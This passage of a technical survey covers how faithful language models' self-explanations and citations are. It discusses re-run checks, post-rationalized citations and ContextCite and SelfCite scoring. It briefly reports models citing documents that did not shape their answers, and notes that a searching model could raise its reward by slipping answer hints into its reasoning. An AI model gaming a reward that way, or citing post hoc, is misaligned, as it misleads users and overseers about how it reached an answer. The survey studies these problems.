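The re-run needs a new conversation because the old one contains the answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, require this in tests where a model edits a text to change its own prediction. If the instruction to aim for "positive" is still in the conversation, the model may output "positive" because of the instruction rather than the edit.

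Keeping the earlier instructions can greatly raise or lower the share of edits that produce the intended answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) ran models on their own edited texts with and without those instructions. In one set of results, keeping the instructions raised the share from 62 to 99 percent for one model and from 70 to 99 percent for another. In another set, it lowered one model's share from 45 to 18 percent.

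Even in a new conversation, a language model can give the same input different labels, because it usually chooses each token at random according to its probability. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that this undermines existing tests of faithfulness, which assume that a model's prediction on a given input is fixed.

Suppose a model outputs "supported" in 90 percent of runs on the full Fenwell page and in 80 percent of runs on sentence 2, and "refuted" otherwise. One run on each will give the same label

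0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the time.

Two runs on the full page would agree only 82 percent of the time, so most of the failures come from ordinary variation, not from the missing sentences. Comparing label frequencies over many runs is fairer. Always taking the most probable token removes most of the variation, but the label alone doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another label.

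### Answers from memory

A language model will probably output "supported" for the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor" whichever sentence it receives, because it learned who Kumar is during training. Both the sentence about *Hera Pheri* and a sentence about his birthplace would pass the check.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also causally influenced the statement. A model may answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then look for a document that agrees, which they call *post-rationalization*. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reply is the same as if the model had used the document. Rerunning the model on the cited document can't detect this, because the answer will still be Berlin.

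They report that up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control.

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. A program copies four words from one of the answer's sentences to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
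3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for that sentence, the copied words have attracted the citation.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The program then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still available.

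The citation moved in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 2.9 percent on a set of web questions. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 57 percent, because the earlier experiment used a different model and counted only replies that repeated the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan found that 60 to 74 percent of replies repeated those words even when nobody had planted them.

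The control is important because a high raw rate can be misleading. In another version, the program added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time, but it did so every time without the added words. A verify step likewise needs a control that measures how often the answer changes when nothing has been removed.

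When a citation moves, it shows that matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but the model may still have used the Ledger article when it first answered. Three versions of the model that developers had trained to search, with rewards only for correct answers, were no better. Their rates were mostly within a few points of the original model's, and the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 7 points.

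A simple way to test whether a model is answering from memory is to ask it the question without any text. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) did this with questions about Mexican regulations. Models answered correctly 97 to 100 percent of the time with the evidence and 16 to 36 percent without it, so memory explains only a small part of their success. A pass on such a question is therefore much more informative than a pass on the Kumar claim.

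Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on questions about real documents and about fictitious versions of those documents. Models did worse on the fictitious versions, but their wrong answers were seldom the answer to the original question, so they evidently reasoned better about familiar names. A quotation about a well-known person might therefore pass the check when an equally clear one about an unknown person fails.

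### The option to decline

A sentiment classifier has to choose a label even for an empty text. A language model can output "unknown", but may not unless the prompt offers that option. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, a 2024 study of Gemma and Llama models, hiding an entire review changed the positive or negative label only half the time. Gemma-2B labelled every hidden review "negative", so any quotation would pass as sufficient for that label. Llama 3-8B's output mentioned the missing review in only 19 percent of cases.

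Madsen and colleagues let the model answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and tell it that some words may have been removed. They use the same prompt for the full and the altered text. Otherwise, the model might decline more often only because a different prompt for the altered text made declining easier.

Models differ in how readily they decline to answer. Khan and Bhuyan gave four related models the same passages and told them to answer "I don't know" if the passages were inadequate. The models declined to answer between 15 and 52 percent of the questions. If a model declines to answer when given the full text, it gives no label for a quotation to support.

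The option to decline can also hide answers a model could give from memory. On questions without evidence, *MexRegQA* compared a prompt that allowed models to decline with one that required an answer. Eight of the ten models showed no significant difference, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.7 points higher when it had to answer, and Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.5 points higher. To test whether a model could have answered from memory, a developer should therefore require an answer in the run without text.

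### GPT-4 and Gemini with human-marked evidence

Elbakian and Carton tested how much the relevant evidence affects a language model's answers, using 300 items from each of five datasets. One is MultiRC, which the earlier experiments also used. SciFact pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and WikiAttack contains Wikipedia comments that may include personal attacks. Evidence Inference asks how two treatments compare, and HealthFC asks whether clinical evidence supports a health claim. The prompts included a few solved examples, but the models had no further training.

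The table gives percent accuracy with the full document, with only the gold evidence, and with the document without its gold evidence. Newer models have superseded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5.

| Dataset | GPT-4: document | Gold only | Gold deleted | Gemini 1.5: document | Gold only | Gold deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 82.7 | 66.3 | 89.2 | 79.7 | 66.6 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 90.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 89.0 | 58.7 |
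| WikiAttack | 77.7 | 91.7 | 53.3 | 70.3 | 90.1 | 56.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 80.9 | 92.0 | 72.1 | 76.7 | 89.3 | 69.8 |
| HealthFC | 73.3 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 86.3 | 68.7 |

On four of the five datasets, both models did better with the gold evidence alone than with the whole document, because the annotators had already found the relevant passage. On MultiRC, where sentences depend more on each other, removing the context hurt performance somewhat.

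The gains on SciFact and WikiAttack may have another cause. In both datasets, annotators had nothing to mark in some items, like the harmless comments that Carton and colleagues tested, so the marked text is empty and a model can guess the label from that alone. This would explain why GPT-4 reached 91.7 percent on WikiAttack with only the marked text, but 81.3 percent with the marked text and the whole comment.

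Elbakian and Carton also asked the models to quote evidence, and found that they often missed much of the evidence people had marked. To see whether this mattered, they checked whether the model could still predict the correct label in those cases when the marked evidence was removed from the document. GPT-4 did so in 64 percent of the cases on MultiRC, 52 percent on SciFact, 69 percent on HealthFC and 76 percent on Evidence Inference, but in only 5 of 15 cases on WikiAttack.

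They conclude that the missed evidence was often redundant, because the document contained other evidence for the same answer. A quotation can therefore be sufficient even if it overlaps little with the gold rationale. But these percentages probably overstate redundancy, since a model can also get the right label by guessing, from memory or by default, as BERT did with most of the false answers on MultiRC.

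The order of the label and the quotation made little difference. GPT-4 was right on 87.0 percent of the SciFact items when it gave the label first and 83.3 percent when it quoted first. Its accuracy was also slightly higher with the label first on MultiRC and HealthFC, while Gemini showed no significant differences. Asking for the label first, as predict-select-verify requires, therefore does not seem to reduce accuracy.

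Elbakian and Carton re-ran the models on evidence that people had marked and compared the results with the correct label instead of the model's first answer, so these experiments don't verify any of the models' quotations. They asked whether a bad quotation is a sign of a wrong label. On SciFact it seemed to be, since GPT-4's quotations had an F1 of 0.76 against the gold evidence when its label was right and 0.11 when its label was wrong. Part of that difference probably comes from the scoring, which counts any quotation as wrong where annotators marked nothing.

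### Models re-run on their own explanations

Several other studies do use the model's own selections, but most test what happens when the selected words are removed. This is closer to testing whether the words are necessary than to the verify step, which tests whether they are sufficient. Madsen and colleagues asked models to list the words they needed to determine the answer, replaced those words with a marker, and ran the model on the result. They counted the list as faithful if the model could no longer make its prediction.

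Faithfulness varied by model and task. The lists from the largest Llama 2 model were faithful for a simple reasoning task and for judging whether one text follows from another, but not for film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than any other model. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the largest Llama 2 model, so an unlucky prompt alone doesn't explain its failures.

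Training can improve such lists. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used versions of Llama 2 called Tulu 2. For each text x, they found the word w whose removal most lowered the model's confidence in its own label ŷ:

influence(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They then trained the model to name that word when a user asks for the most important one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which removing the named word changed the model's label.

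| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 12.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| SNLI | 19.9 | 45.7 | 17.7 | 29.9 |
| AG News | 24.8 | 19.9 | 18.5 | 28.1 |

The scores rose in five of six cases. On the tweets, even the most influential word changed the 7B model's label only 34.2 percent of the time, so most tweets had no single necessary word. The trained model's 30 percent was therefore close to the best possible score. Training the models on correct labels alone had little effect or lowered the score.

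The improvement also carried over to other kinds of explanation. A model trained to name an important word became better at editing a sentence to reverse its own prediction. This suggests the training taught it more than how to format its answers. Doi and colleagues didn't test whether the named words were sufficient by themselves, but the same approach could use the words that best preserve the label.

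Larger models seem to be better at predicting their own responses. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make a small edit to a text that would reverse their own label, then ran each model on its edited text. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models were also more likely to edit words that human annotators had marked.

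Asking a model to identify the key evidence before editing made its edits smaller and more consistent with human rationales, but the edits reversed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the prompt led the models to choose words that look like evidence rather than words that determined their predictions. The same could happen when a user asks a model for supporting quotations.

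A model can also pass a re-run by changing or quoting too much. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models asked to edit an input to reverse their own prediction tend to make edits that work but are much larger than necessary, and that they succeed less often when they have to keep the edits small. Similarly, a model could pass a verify step by quoting the whole page.

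*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) tests sufficiency more directly. It had models explain in several written steps whether a news item was real or fake, ranked the steps by how much they contributed to the label, and calculated the label's probability from the top ones alone. Even when the label was correct, two steps were enough for only about 2.8 percent of the explanations, and four or fewer for about 12.9 percent. However, the steps are in the model's own words, so unlike quotations, they may contain facts or arguments that aren't in the news item.

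Self-explanations do better in a different test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined whether a model's explanation of one answer helps others predict that model's answers to related questions. In all five model families, the model's own explanations helped more than those from a different model. One comparison swapped explanations between Claude models and GPT-5.2. So an explanation can contain information about a model's behaviour even if a particular quotation fails to reproduce the model's answer.

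### ContextCite and the sources of a generated answer

When a model writes several sentences instead of a label, there may be no fixed list of answers to compare. A re-run on a different selection of the text can instead measure the probability the model assigns to its original statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea to find the sentences that lead a model to make a statement. It distinguishes these from sentences that merely support the statement, which most citations are meant to provide.

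Given a text C and a question Q, the probability of a response R is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. ContextCite uses three steps to estimate how much each sentence in C affects this probability.

1. It deletes a random selection of sentences and calculates the probability of the original response from the rest. It repeats this, for example, 32 times.
2. It converts the probabilities to log-odds and fits a simple model in which each sentence adds a fixed amount. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of these amounts to zero.
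3. The fitted amounts are the sentences' scores.

The first Fenwell predictor matches the simple model exactly, so with enough runs, and ignoring LASSO's tendency to shrink the amounts, ContextCite would recover 2.0 for sentence 2, 1.5 for sentence 3 and so on. The second predictor doesn't match it, because sentence 2 adds 2.0 only if sentence 4 is missing. That happens in half of the random selections, so sentence 2 would score about 1.0, although deleting it from the full page has no effect.

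A small number of runs can be enough because few sentences in real texts seem to matter for any one statement. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two small language models on summaries and questions, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or outperformed scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. ContextCite can also show when a model answered from memory, because then no sentence should have much influence.

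They also had Llama-3-8B answer questions again from only the highest-scoring sentences. They compared the new answers with the correct ones, whereas a verify step would compare them with the model's first answers. Accuracy improved, probably because the selection left out distracting text. This means that some answers changed, and a verify step would have rejected the selection in those cases.

### SelfCite

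ContextCite needs many runs for each response. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, let the model propose its own citations and use two re-runs to score each one. For a statement r with cited sentences E, the scores are

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

The *hold* and *drop* scores are ERASER's sufficiency and comprehensiveness with logarithms of the probabilities. The sign of the first is reversed, so higher is better for both. Their sum is the reward:

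reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

If the label "supported" stands in for the statement, the Fenwell page gives these values.

| Cited sentences | Hold | Drop | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.07 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| Whole page | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The reward favours leaving out sentence 4, which is evidence against the answer, and citing every sentence that counts towards it, including the remark about the ferry. Chuang and colleagues therefore exclude citations of more than 384 tokens unless they are a single sentence.

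The probability on the full text cancels out of the sum, so the reward compares the cited sentences only with the remaining ones. A citation can therefore score well without being sufficient. For example, if a statement needs two facts and the citation contains one, the statement may be improbable with that fact alone but even less probable without it. To check sufficiency, a developer has to examine the hold score separately and set a limit for it.

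The experiments started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. For each statement, SelfCite sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement and were all relevant. The table gives the resulting F1, averaged over five tasks.

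| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 256 runs | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Trained on the chosen citations | 77.9 |
| Trained, then best of ten | 79.1 |

On questions that need facts from several documents, choosing citations by the hold score alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 67.0, the drop score alone raised it to 66.6, and their sum raised it to 68.8. Always choosing the longest citation gave 65.1, so length explains only a small part of the gain. But the chosen citations tended to be slightly longer, and training the model on them without correcting for length made it cite nearly twice as much text as before and lowered its F1 to 60.5.

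GPT-4o's judgements show that the citations became more useful to a reader, but the study reports no pass rates for individual citations, so we can't tell how often a cited passage would have led the model to make the same statement. The comparison with ContextCite is also a little unfair, since ContextCite is designed to find sentences that influenced the model, while GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statement.

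The re-runs in SelfCite also keep the earlier part of the response. If the model has already written that cars first crossed the Fenwell Bridge in 1936, a later statement that the bridge opened before 1950 will be probable whatever the model cites for it. A strict verify step would remove that earlier text.

*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) does remove it, in a method for training models that search for documents. To measure how useful the documents D are for a question x, it calculates the average log-probability of the L tokens in the correct answer y:

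score(D) = (1/L) · Σ log p(yₗ | x, D, earlier tokens of y)

The scoring model receives only the question and the documents. If it also received the searching model's reasoning, the searching model could raise its score by including hints about possible answers, without finding any evidence. The score uses the correct answer as y, so it measures whether the documents lead to that answer. A verify step would have to use the model's own answer as y.

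### When the answer stays the same without the evidence

Recent tests confirm that an unchanged answer can be weak evidence that a text is sufficient. *SELD* (2026) studies systems that shorten a text before a language model reads it, which can remove something the answer needs. In one test, which used questions that require several facts, models received a version of the evidence that no longer contained the answer. They still gave the same correct answer for 18.3 to 22.4 percent of the questions they had answered correctly from the original evidence. A same-label check would have accepted the inadequate version in each of these cases.

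In another test, *SELD* deleted one key sentence and looked at cases where a model's answer stayed the same. In six of ten pairings with a model from another family, deleting that sentence changed the other model's answer more often than deleting an unimportant stretch of text of equal length. The sentence therefore contained something relevant, even though the first model's answer didn't change without it. *SELD* looks for such losses in the probabilities the model gives to other possible words, which users of an online model may not be able to see.

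Citations can also look perfect when uncited text affects the answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a case in which a model answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked. The researchers then removed each of the ten available documents in turn. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. The uncited documents may have mattered because they were about other American filmmakers. This is a single case, and some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, the two cited documents would probably have passed a verify step on their own.
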